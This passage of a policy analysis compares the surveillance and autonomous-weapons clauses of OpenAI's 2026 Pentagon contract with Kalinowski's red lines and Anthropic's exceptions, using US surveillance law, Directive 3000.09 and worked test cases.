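OpenAI's contract is harder to compare because the surveillance clauses the company published don't use the word "mass". The February text mostly refers to existing law, and the 2 March text depends on what the Pentagon intends. Readers can't tell what either version adds without knowing what the law already forbids and where it gives courts no role.

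### Where American law requires a court

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Investigators usually need a warrant to search a home or read someone's messages, and a judge grants one only on probable cause. In 2018 the Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to some phone-location records.

Agencies can often get similar records without a warrant by buying them from data brokers, and the government's own lawyers have decided whether these purchases are lawful. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the executive branch has never publicly explained how the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that lawyers at the Defense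 Intelligence Agency had approved its purchases of Americans' location data.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers wiretaps and other electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government ordinarily applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order against a particular target. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and must propose rules for limiting what it keeps about U.S. persons. The court hears only the government's side. The attorney general can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without the court, but only of channels or property that foreign powers alone use or control, and only if it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

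Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, gave the court a much smaller role. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate order for each target. The court reviewed the general procedures for choosing targets, storing the data and searching it once a year. When Americans write to a foreign target, their messages are collected too, which officials call incidental collection. An analyst can later search the data for a particular American.

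Courts disagree on whether such a search needs a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in New York in December 2024 gave some support to the view that it does, but the surveillance court has rejected that view.

Executive Order 12333 is a presidential order, so a president can rewrite it without Congress. Agencies don't need a court's approval to collect under it. It allows them to gather communications outside the United States, including Americans' communications that they pick up incidentally. Laperruque lists several programmes that collected data on millions of people under the order, including CO-TRAVELER and Dishfire. The military and intelligence agencies also rely on it when they buy data in bulk.

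OpenAI's clauses cite one more law, the National Security Act of 1947, but that mainly concerns how the intelligence agencies are organised and overseen.

### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 was in force when OpenAI signed, but it expired on 12 June 2026. Collection has continued because court approvals last until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court approved the latest ones on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, so they run until March 2027. Yahoo challenged a similar arrangement during a lapse in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply.

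In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives, while Wyden and others, who have long sought a warrant requirement, insist on major reforms. Congress could add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which it has to pass anyway. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) argued that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if the decision were delayed. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

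If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March. This would bring the law closer to Kalinowski's line than it was when she resigned. But two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might involve no court, which would move the law away from her line.

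### The February text

The clause OpenAI first published has three sentences on surveillance. The first requires "any handling of private information" in intelligence activities to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and certain Pentagon directives.

The published passage doesn't define "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this wording would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that records on open sale aren't private, and one could reply that a person's movements are private no matter who sells them. A company that wanted to forbid the use of purchased data had no reason to leave the question open.

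The list of laws adds little protection, since the Pentagon has to obey them anyway. Executive Order 12333 is a particularly odd safeguard to list, because agencies use it mainly as a source of permission. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, cited the order when he wrote that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

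The directives are more useful, because OpenAI's clause describes them as "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". This should rule out an intelligence project aimed only at domestic politics. But the Pentagon writes its own directives, and Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies.

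OpenAI answered that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post written in consultation with a national security lawyer, called this a highly non-standard reading.

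The published text also gives little support to OpenAI's claim that the contract is tied to the law of February 2026. The clause on weapons cites a Pentagon directive by its exact date, but the surveillance clause doesn't date Executive Order 12333 or the directives it mentions. (The years attached to the two statutes are part of their names.) Even if OpenAI is right, tying the contract to that date would preserve gaps in the law, which then allowed the Pentagon to buy data and allowed warrantless searches under Section 702.

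The clause then forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". This does not rule out monitoring with constraints, and every surveillance programme has some internal rules. The last few words are hard to parse, but they seem to mean that constraints are enough if they satisfy the listed laws. On that reading, the sentence forbids only monitoring that is already illegal.

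The remaining sentence rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", so it too follows the law and its exceptions. That act restricts the military's role in civilian policing.

OpenAI said its contract made explicit that lawful use did not cover mass domestic surveillance, but the published February passage doesn't do this. Another part of the contract may, but OpenAI was trying to reassure the public and would presumably have quoted it.

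### The text of 2 March

The revision, which followed a weekend of criticism, is a real improvement. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of any U.S. person or national. Because the clause omits the qualifiers "mass" and "unconstrained", it can protect a single person. OpenAI's press statement of 7 March, "no domestic surveillance", therefore seems more like a fair summary of the new clause than a slip.

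According to Altman's memo in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, the new text was an addition to the old one. The contract therefore still permitted use for all lawful purposes. Axios' sources said the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not yet formally signed it.

Much of the ban's effect depends on its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". They might mean only that the ban agrees with the law, or they might limit it to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case the revision achieves very little. The list that follows omits Executive Order 12333, but it begins with "including", so the order could still count as an applicable law.

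Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Agencies generally justify surveillance under Executive Order 12333 by claiming that they collect Americans' data incidentally. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the military would have obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

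The word "intentionally" has an innocent explanation. Almost any large foreign dataset contains some Americans, and a contract that barred the Pentagon from touching their data even by accident would be nearly impossible to follow. But the word also allows the collection of Americans' data when the buyer fully expects it. OpenAI could have kept the word and added a ban on picking out Americans from data gathered incidentally.

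In the next sentence, the Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. An outright ban would have been simpler and probably stronger. Still, having the Pentagon's understanding in writing would help OpenAI if officials later claimed a narrower meaning.

The published text defines none of the three activities. The government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance for a model to compile dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about definitions doesn't depend on his credibility.

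The strongest part of the revision extends the ban to tracking "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The word "use" is hard to reconcile with the idea that only collecting data counts as surveillance. The Pentagon could still argue that a single search isn't "tracking", or that records without names aren't "identifiable". But on an ordinary reading, the phrase forbids something the Pentagon considers legal, which the February text never clearly did. On paper, the revision is at least as strict about bought data as Anthropic's exception, because the ban applies at any scale.

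### How OpenAI answered its critics

Most of the early criticism concerned the February text. Jain told Nolan that an AI model analysing massive amounts of lawfully bought data could "in effect" carry out mass surveillance. Field (2026) argued in The Verge article *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* that the law does not provide the protection Altman claimed. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, a source told The Verge that every one of OpenAI's terms comes down to whether a use is "technically legal". OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters denied that the deal allowed mass surveillance.

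Mulligan gave a worse answer when someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept called this false, at least by the Pentagon's own account, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes such collection by the Defense Department. Wyden also told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' location and browsing data for years. If Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, believed what she wrote, she had misunderstood the gap that most worried Anthropic.

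Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, defended the revised deal in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He thought critics focused too much on "legalese", and that a contract matters because it records a shared understanding. Here, he wrote, both sides understood that the Pentagon would not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available information.

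Barak is right that most contracts work because both sides want them to. But some evidence suggests the Pentagon saw commercial data differently. Michael, who had negotiated with both companies, complained on X that Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon "from using any *PUBLIC* database", according to Transformer. He said this would hurt military readiness. A few days later the Pentagon agreed to a clause restricting bought data. It may have changed its mind or read the clause more narrowly than Barak did.

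Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, added to the doubt by writing that OpenAI's contract simply permitted "all lawful use". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said the mixed messages "at best" made OpenAI look "not fully on top of this", according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Rozenshtein, who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, offered The Intercept two explanations. OpenAI might know that its red lines are empty and have written clauses for publicity, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. He thought only releasing the contract would settle the matter. That seems right about the meaning of the deal as a whole, because a definition or an order-of-precedence clause elsewhere in the contract could change the effect of every sentence OpenAI published. Even the full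 text might not settle what "surveillance" means if no clause defines it.

### Three test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. In each, a hypothetical Pentagon analyst wants to use an AI model for the work.

**Bought phone-location data used to identify protesters.** The analyst buys location records from a broker, finds the phones that were at a demonstration and works out who owns them. No judge is involved, so this crosses Kalinowski's line whatever the size of the demonstration. Anthropic's exception would cover identifying people in a large crowd, which is close to the example Amodei had in mind. It's less clear whether identifying twelve people outside a military base would count as "mass" surveillance.

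OpenAI's February text doesn't clearly forbid an analyst from using commercially acquired data to track Americans. The records may not be "private information", and the requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose applies only to intelligence activities. If troops were deployed to an American city, the Pentagon could describe the tracking as protecting the troops, which is arguably neither intelligence nor law enforcement. The March text very probably forbids the tracking, because it is deliberate and uses commercially acquired data.

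An analyst might search, without a warrant, for an American's email address in a database of foreign-intelligence communications collected under Section 702. Anthropic's exception permits this because one search is not mass surveillance. OpenAI's February text also permits it if the search follows the rules.

It is unclear how Kalinowski's line applies here, because she wrote "judicial oversight" rather than "a warrant". No judge approves the individual search, but the surveillance court reviews the rules for searches every year. Someone could reasonably call that oversight, although most people who use the phrase probably mean that a judge considers the particular case. This doubt would not arise for data collected under Executive Order 12333, because a court need not have approved even the rules.

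The March text is also ambiguous about this search. An ordinary reader would say the contract forbids the search, because it deliberately targets an American. In the government's view, the surveillance ended when the agency collected the emails, and the search is only a use of existing data. The phrase about "use" doesn't resolve this, because it refers to commercially acquired information, and the agency didn't buy these emails.

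After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk without warrants. It later put the programme under the surveillance court, which approved it using Section 215, a FISA provision on business records. Congress ended the programme in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. The court-approved version passes Kalinowski's test as she worded it, though she might well still have disliked it, because the court met in secret and heard only from the government. Anthropic's exception rules out the programme because it covered records from across the country.

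OpenAI's clause in the February text would have allowed the programme while the court approved it, because it was lawful and had constraints, but would have forbidden it once Congress ended it. The March text probably forbids it in both periods, although the Pentagon could argue that the real targets were foreign terrorists and that it held Americans' records only to find them.

| Case | Kalinowski's line | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, 2 March |
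|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought location data used to identify protesters | Rules it out | Rules it out for a large crowd; unclear for a small one | Doesn't clearly rule it out | Very probably rules it out |
| Warrantless search for one American in Section 702 data | Probably rules it out, unless yearly review of the rules counts as oversight | Permits it | Permits it | Unclear: depends on whether a search is "surveillance" |
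| Court-approved bulk phone records | Permits it | Rules it out | Permits it while the law does | Probably rules it out |

On an ordinary reading, the March text may rule out all three, which neither Kalinowski's line nor Anthropic's exception does. It is also stricter than her line in one respect, because it has no express exception for surveillance that a judge has approved. A court-ordered wiretap of an American suspected of spying would satisfy her condition, but it is literally intentional domestic surveillance.

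This makes it harder to explain her resignation by the surveillance terms alone. By 7 March, OpenAI had published a clause that, taken at face value, covered her concern and more. She could still have objected if she expected the Pentagon to interpret the terms as Carson and Laperruque feared, or if she wanted an explicit role for a court, since neither OpenAI text requires a judge's approval where the law doesn't. But she didn't make either point in her posts.

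### Is the exclusion of the NSA in the contract?

The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the surveillance described above, is part of the Pentagon. On 2 March, the Pentagon gave an assurance that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. If that assurance is binding, it would, for example, remove most of the practical risk in the Section 702 case, because the NSA is the Pentagon agency that routinely searches that data.

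OpenAI reported this assurance in its own summary, not in the contract language it quoted, and wrote only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it. The Pentagon could have done so in a clause, a letter or a remark in a meeting. Altman's statement that serving these agencies would need "a follow-on modification" suggests that the existing contract doesn't cover them, but a contract can leave out an agency without forbidding it to use OpenAI's technology.

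Mulligan had already told Brown that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code, according to Nolan. The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency do most of their work under Title 50, while ordinary military operations come under Title 10. The Defense Intelligence Agency works under both, and Jain said that excluding Title 50 would narrow the risk but not "solve the problem". The 2 March exclusion is better in this respect because it applies to intelligence agencies whichever law they work under.

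Carson doubted that the exclusion was in the contract, because he found it hard to believe that the Pentagon had agreed to keep OpenAI's models away from urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Rozenshtein argued that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract rather than in a tweet. Mulligan didn't produce the wording. She told a user on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language", and that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

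The records published since then don't settle whether the exclusion is a contract term. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract update dated 27 February, three days before OpenAI announced the exclusion. The public evidence shows only that OpenAI says it received an assurance of the exclusion. The contract may also include it, but nobody has published such a term. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that secret agreements have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

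Even a written exclusion would leave gaps. Laperruque asked whether intelligence staff could use the models while serving in a joint task force, or have another part of the Pentagon run a request for them. Some of the activity also takes place outside the intelligence agencies. Special Operations Command, which received the prayer-app data, is a military command, so excluding the NSA would not have stopped it from running OpenAI's models on those records.

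## Lethal force: the three positions compared

OpenAI revised its contract language on 2 March but changed only the surveillance terms. The weapons clause stayed as the company had first published it, so any gap between it and Kalinowski's line on lethal force remained when she resigned five days later.

Whether there was a gap between the positions depends on differences in wording that people often overlook. Kalinowski wrote of "lethal autonomy without human authorization". In his post announcing the deal, quoted by The Intercept, Altman promised "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". OpenAI's published red line was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its contract bars the Pentagon from using a model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human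 control". Anthropic had asked for an exception covering fully autonomous weapons.

### Authorization, responsibility and control

A person gives authorization before a weapon fires. Control is the ability to steer or stop the weapon while it operates. Responsibility may matter only afterwards, when somebody has to answer for what happened. A strike can have one of these without the others. An officer might approve a target but be unable to recall the missile, and a commander might face a court martial over a drone's mistake without having approved the target or been able to prevent the attack.

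Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for keeping people involved. They can catch a machine's inexplicable mistakes, and they can refuse an illegal order, such as an order to shoot protesters. Both reasons apply only if a person has to act before the weapon fires. Punishing a commander later may deter the next one, but it gives nobody the chance to refuse, and it does little good if the commander's superiors wanted the illegal strike.

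Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, contrasts Altman's phrase with Anthropic's call for "proper oversight", which implies that people take part before or during the decision. Altman's promise of human responsibility "including for autonomous weapon systems" suggests that he was offering less, because it describes how to use such weapons and does not rule out directing them.

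Authorization is also ambiguous, because a single approval can be narrow or broad. A person could approve an attack on one truck, on a particular column of trucks, or on any military truck that a drone finds in a valley over the next hour. A senior official could also approve a type of weapon for service and leave the rest to the units that use it. If that counts as authorization, Kalinowski's red line forbids almost nothing, since armies usually field only weapons that someone has approved.

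Kalinowski didn't specify whether she meant human authorization of each strike or of a whole mission. Her phrase implies that lethal autonomy *with* human authorization is possible. By the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that needs a person to choose every target isn't autonomous, so her phrase is weak evidence that she may have been willing to accept a commander's approval of a whole mission. But she was writing a short post, and she might have used "autonomy" for a drone that finds a target and then waits for a person's approval before firing. Most readers would probably take her to mean that a person should approve each strike.

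OpenAI's red line rules out a use of the model no matter who approves it. Anthropic's exception also rules out a use, but only for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. The contract clause requires only what the law and Pentagon policy require.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version by date. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override, provided they don't need the operator's input to attack.

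A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, and even choose when to fire, but it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary's example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify.

Under the directive, a weapon is fairly clearly autonomous if its operator only approves a class of targets in advance. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, for example, has left the selection to the drone. If the operator selects one formation, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive allows both, but autonomous weapons usually need more scrutiny.

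Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the original version had the same gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise this judgment when they plan a mission or switch a weapon on, and the standard doesn't require them to exercise it again before each strike.

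Some flexibility makes sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles shouldn't need the same kind of supervision as a drone that hunts people. But the Pentagon itself decides what supervision is appropriate for the weapons it wants to use.

The directive partly makes up for this vagueness by requiring senior officials to review weapons. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with both Anthropic and OpenAI, holds one of these three posts. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

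The reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They must also check that engineers have a plan for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to defeat it, and that lawyers review the weapon. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. That rule is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human decision during an autonomous attack, and it applies only when the weapon can't stay within those limits.

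Some weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous defences, supervised by an operator, that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by hitting materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- similar supervised defences that protect drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

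These weapons must still meet the general standards for human judgment and testing. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the testing rules.

It is hard to know how much effect the review has in practice. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

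The directive does not require a human to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must select the target, but one selection can cover a whole group. The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, made this point to Breaking Defense (2023) when the revised version came out. Lawfare described the belief that the directive bans certain weapons as a widespread misperception inside and outside the Pentagon.

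### The rewrite that Trump ordered in June

The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop. The deadline fell in early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it might have finished one without releasing it.

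Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to warn that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He wrote that a hastily fielded system could hit friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary might manipulate the system into doing so to turn a host country against American bases.

Others want the rewrite to extend the policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions, partly because some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

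NSPM-11 leans towards responsibility. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the updated directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect that chain of command. A drone that attacks without anyone approving its targets could meet this aim if a commander answers for it.

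Congress could impose firmer rules. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill, but the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the draft's prospects as uncertain. If Congress required human control, OpenAI's clause would automatically become stricter, because it applies wherever "law" requires such control.

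The Pentagon wants many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memorandum calls for it to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Oversight has not grown at the same pace. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, the month OpenAI signed. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, but that requirement offers less assurance if few people are there to check compliance.

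### What the contract clause forbids

The clause applies only if the model "independently" directs an autonomous weapon where some law, regulation or policy "requires human control". The human control condition is the most problematic, because the directive's standard for autonomous weapons is human *judgment*, and it has no general rule that a human must control them.

If "human control" means that a person must select the target, the directive requires it only for weapons that the Pentagon has approved solely as semi-autonomous. For example, the Pentagon might field a drone that can choose its own targets but require an operator to choose them. Using an OpenAI model to choose them instead would violate both the directive and the contract. But if senior officials then approved the drone as an autonomous weapon, the directive would no longer require an operator to choose its targets, and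 the contract would no longer forbid the model from choosing them. Some other law or policy might require human control of particular weapons, but the clause doesn't name one.

OpenAI could argue for a more generous reading, in which "human control" loosely refers to the directive's standard of human judgment. That standard covers every autonomous weapon, so the clause would forbid a model from independently directing any of them, which is close to OpenAI's published red line. But the Pentagon could easily reply that a weapon that has passed senior review already allows appropriate human judgment, so a model running it isn't acting "independently". The Pentagon had also just refused Anthropic a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it seems unlikely to have meant to give OpenAI a broader one a few hours later.

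Astral Codex Ten concluded that the clause does nothing to prohibit autonomous weapons, since the law permits them and the contract follows the law. That is right about weapons the Pentagon has properly approved. But it slightly understates the clause's value, because if the Pentagon violated its own internal policy, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then end the deal.

The next sentence of the contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and cites the directive of 25 January 2023. OpenAI says the contract therefore preserves the weapons policies of that time even if the Pentagon changes them. This is plausible for testing, and it could prove valuable because Trump ordered the rewrite. But the date applies only to the sentence on testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department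 policy" with no date, so a new directive that required less of commanders could arguably weaken it.

OpenAI also has a third red line, against "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems. The matching contract language covers high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. This is nearly Kalinowski's "human authorization". The drafters thus required approval for *other* high-stakes decisions but used the vaguer word "control" for weapons. They may not have intended any difference, but they could easily have written that no OpenAI model may direct a weapon unless a person has approved the target.

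The contract thus falls short of Kalinowski's red line more clearly on weapons than on surveillance. If she wanted a person to approve each strike, the published terms didn't require that, and nothing OpenAI added before she left changed them. This makes it more plausible that she objected to the terms themselves, but doesn't prove it. She never pointed to the clause, and she would have had to look up the directive to see how little the clause adds.

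### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on classifiers, embedded staff and the restriction of its models to the cloud. OpenAI argues that models supplied under the deal cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on an "edge" device, such as the drone itself, and the contract covers only models on central servers.

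This works for one kind of weapon. CSIS explains that most drones today depend on a constant link to a human operator and become useless if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. A fully autonomous drone would plan its route, navigate without GPS, find a target and choose how to strike it after losing contact, which a model on a distant server can't do. A large cloud model also wouldn't be a natural choice for a weapon that has only a second or two to react, because sending messages and running the model both take time.

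But the directive's definition depends on whether a human intervenes after activation, not on where the computer is. Astral Codex Ten gives a counterexample: human pilots already steer drones remotely, and an AI model in the cloud could do the same. If the model chose the targets and ordered the attack without human intervention, the drone and model together would meet the definition. The drone would need a working link, but many battlefields have one at least some of the time.

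A model could also direct weapons without steering any of them. CSIS describes an "orchestration layer", software that combines reports from many sensors, assigns tasks to drones and tracks their locations. Ukraine's version, called Delta, helps manage around 400 types of drones. People still make the decisions to strike, but CSIS expects such software to make more of them, and argues that the lethal decision then lies in the software that commands the drone. That software can run on central servers, so OpenAI's models could be part of it even if they were kept off the drones.

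A more modest use is to rank targets for a person who then decides. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that large models in the cloud carry out much of the "kill chain", the sequence from identifying and tracking a target to attacking it. A cloud-only model could therefore do nearly all the work that leads up to a strike, though this isn't an autonomous weapon if a person really makes the decision.

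The Pentagon might not treat orchestration software as a weapon. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", and CSIS complains that people still picture the drone or the munition when they apply it. If officials classed a cloud model as planning software, it might not have to go through the senior review, and OpenAI's clause would have even less policy to rely on.

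The restriction still has some value. It prevents the military from loading a model into a drone and sending it beyond OpenAI's reach, and it makes any weapon that uses the model depend on a connection that can fail. But it is only a practical obstacle to some autonomous weapons, and OpenAI overstated its effect by writing that autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

### A drone, a target list and a missile defence

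In each of these cases, a company's AI model does the selecting or ranking, and the question is whether each wording would allow it.

**A drone that picks targets inside an approved zone.** A commander approves attacks on any armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square for one hour. A cloud model chooses the vehicles and sends the drone to attack them. Under the directive this is an autonomous weapon, because "any armoured vehicle" is a class and not a specific target group. The military could use it after the senior review, or without that review if the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

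Kalinowski's line permits the attack if approving the zone counts as authorization, and forbids it if someone must approve each vehicle. Altman's principle is satisfied as long as the commander is responsible for the result. OpenAI's red line forbids using the drone because an OpenAI model would be directing an autonomous weapon. The contract clause probably allows it once the Pentagon has approved the weapon. Anthropic's exception probably forbids it because the model both selects and engages the targets, although the Pentagon could argue that a commander who sets the zone is still somewhere in the loop.

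A model could rank possible targets for an officer to accept or reject in seconds. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could review 180 in an hour. The directive treats weapons that rank targets for an operator as semi-autonomous if the operator still makes the decision. It requires displays that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but sets no minimum time for those decisions.

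All five wordings appear to permit this. A person authorizes every strike and can be held responsible for it, and the model neither directs an autonomous weapon nor removes people from the loop. But the officer may contribute very little. Laperruque describes Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each target the AI generated. According to one account, the human added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

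Kalinowski might well have objected to such approvals, but her wording doesn't exclude them. A stricter rule would have to cover what the officer sees and how long the officer has to decide, and neither company published one. These wordings restrict target ranking the least, though it most needs a limit because a large model in the cloud is better suited to ranking targets than to flying a drone.

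**A missile defence that fires automatically.** A crewed warship's defence system chooses which incoming missiles to intercept and fires without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. The directive exempts such a system from senior review because it defends a crewed platform from a sudden attack and its targets are equipment. The exemption is for "local defense", so it wouldn't obviously cover a shield for the whole United States, which was closer to the case Michael put to Amodei in December.

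Kalinowski's line probably permits the system, since shooting down an uncrewed missile isn't lethal in the usual sense. Altman's principle and the contract clause permit it too. OpenAI's red line has no exception for defence, so it forbids the system. It is less clear whether Anthropic's exception covers it. The system chooses and attacks targets automatically, but an operator can intervene, and Amodei had apparently tried to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Astral Codex Ten, which was very critical of OpenAI's deal, regards some missile defences for ships as an appropriate use of full autonomy.

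| Wording | Drone choosing targets in an approved zone | Target list approved in seconds | Automatic missile defence with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalinowski: "human authorization" | Unclear: depends on whether approving a zone is enough | Permits it as worded | Probably permits it |
| Altman: "human responsibility" | Permits it if a commander answers for it | Permits it | Permits it |
| OpenAI's red line: no directing autonomous weapons | Rules it out | Probably permits it | Rules it out as worded |
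| OpenAI's contract clause | Probably permits it after Pentagon approval | Permits it | Permits it |
| Anthropic's exception: fully autonomous weapons | Probably rules it out | Permits it | Unclear; probably permits it |

OpenAI published its red line and its contract clause on the same page as descriptions of the same deal, but the red line has the strictest wording and the clause is among the loosest. The company probably didn't want the red line to rule out every automatic missile defence. But an employee who relied on the red line would have expected the contract to forbid the drone, and the published clause probably doesn't.

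In June, some of Kalinowski's former OpenAI colleagues joined Google employees in telling the California federal court hearing Anthropic's case that lethal autonomous weapons used without human oversight pose several risks, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026). Their brief supported Anthropic's argument that the government had acted arbitrarily in calling it a security risk, and did not challenge OpenAI's own contract. "Oversight" is also a weaker word than Kalinowski's "authorization", because an operator who can only stop an attack oversees it without having approved it. Even so, OpenAI employees were publicly backing a competitor on autonomous weapons more than three months after their own company had signed its contract.

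## How OpenAI's limits would be enforced, and what the released records show

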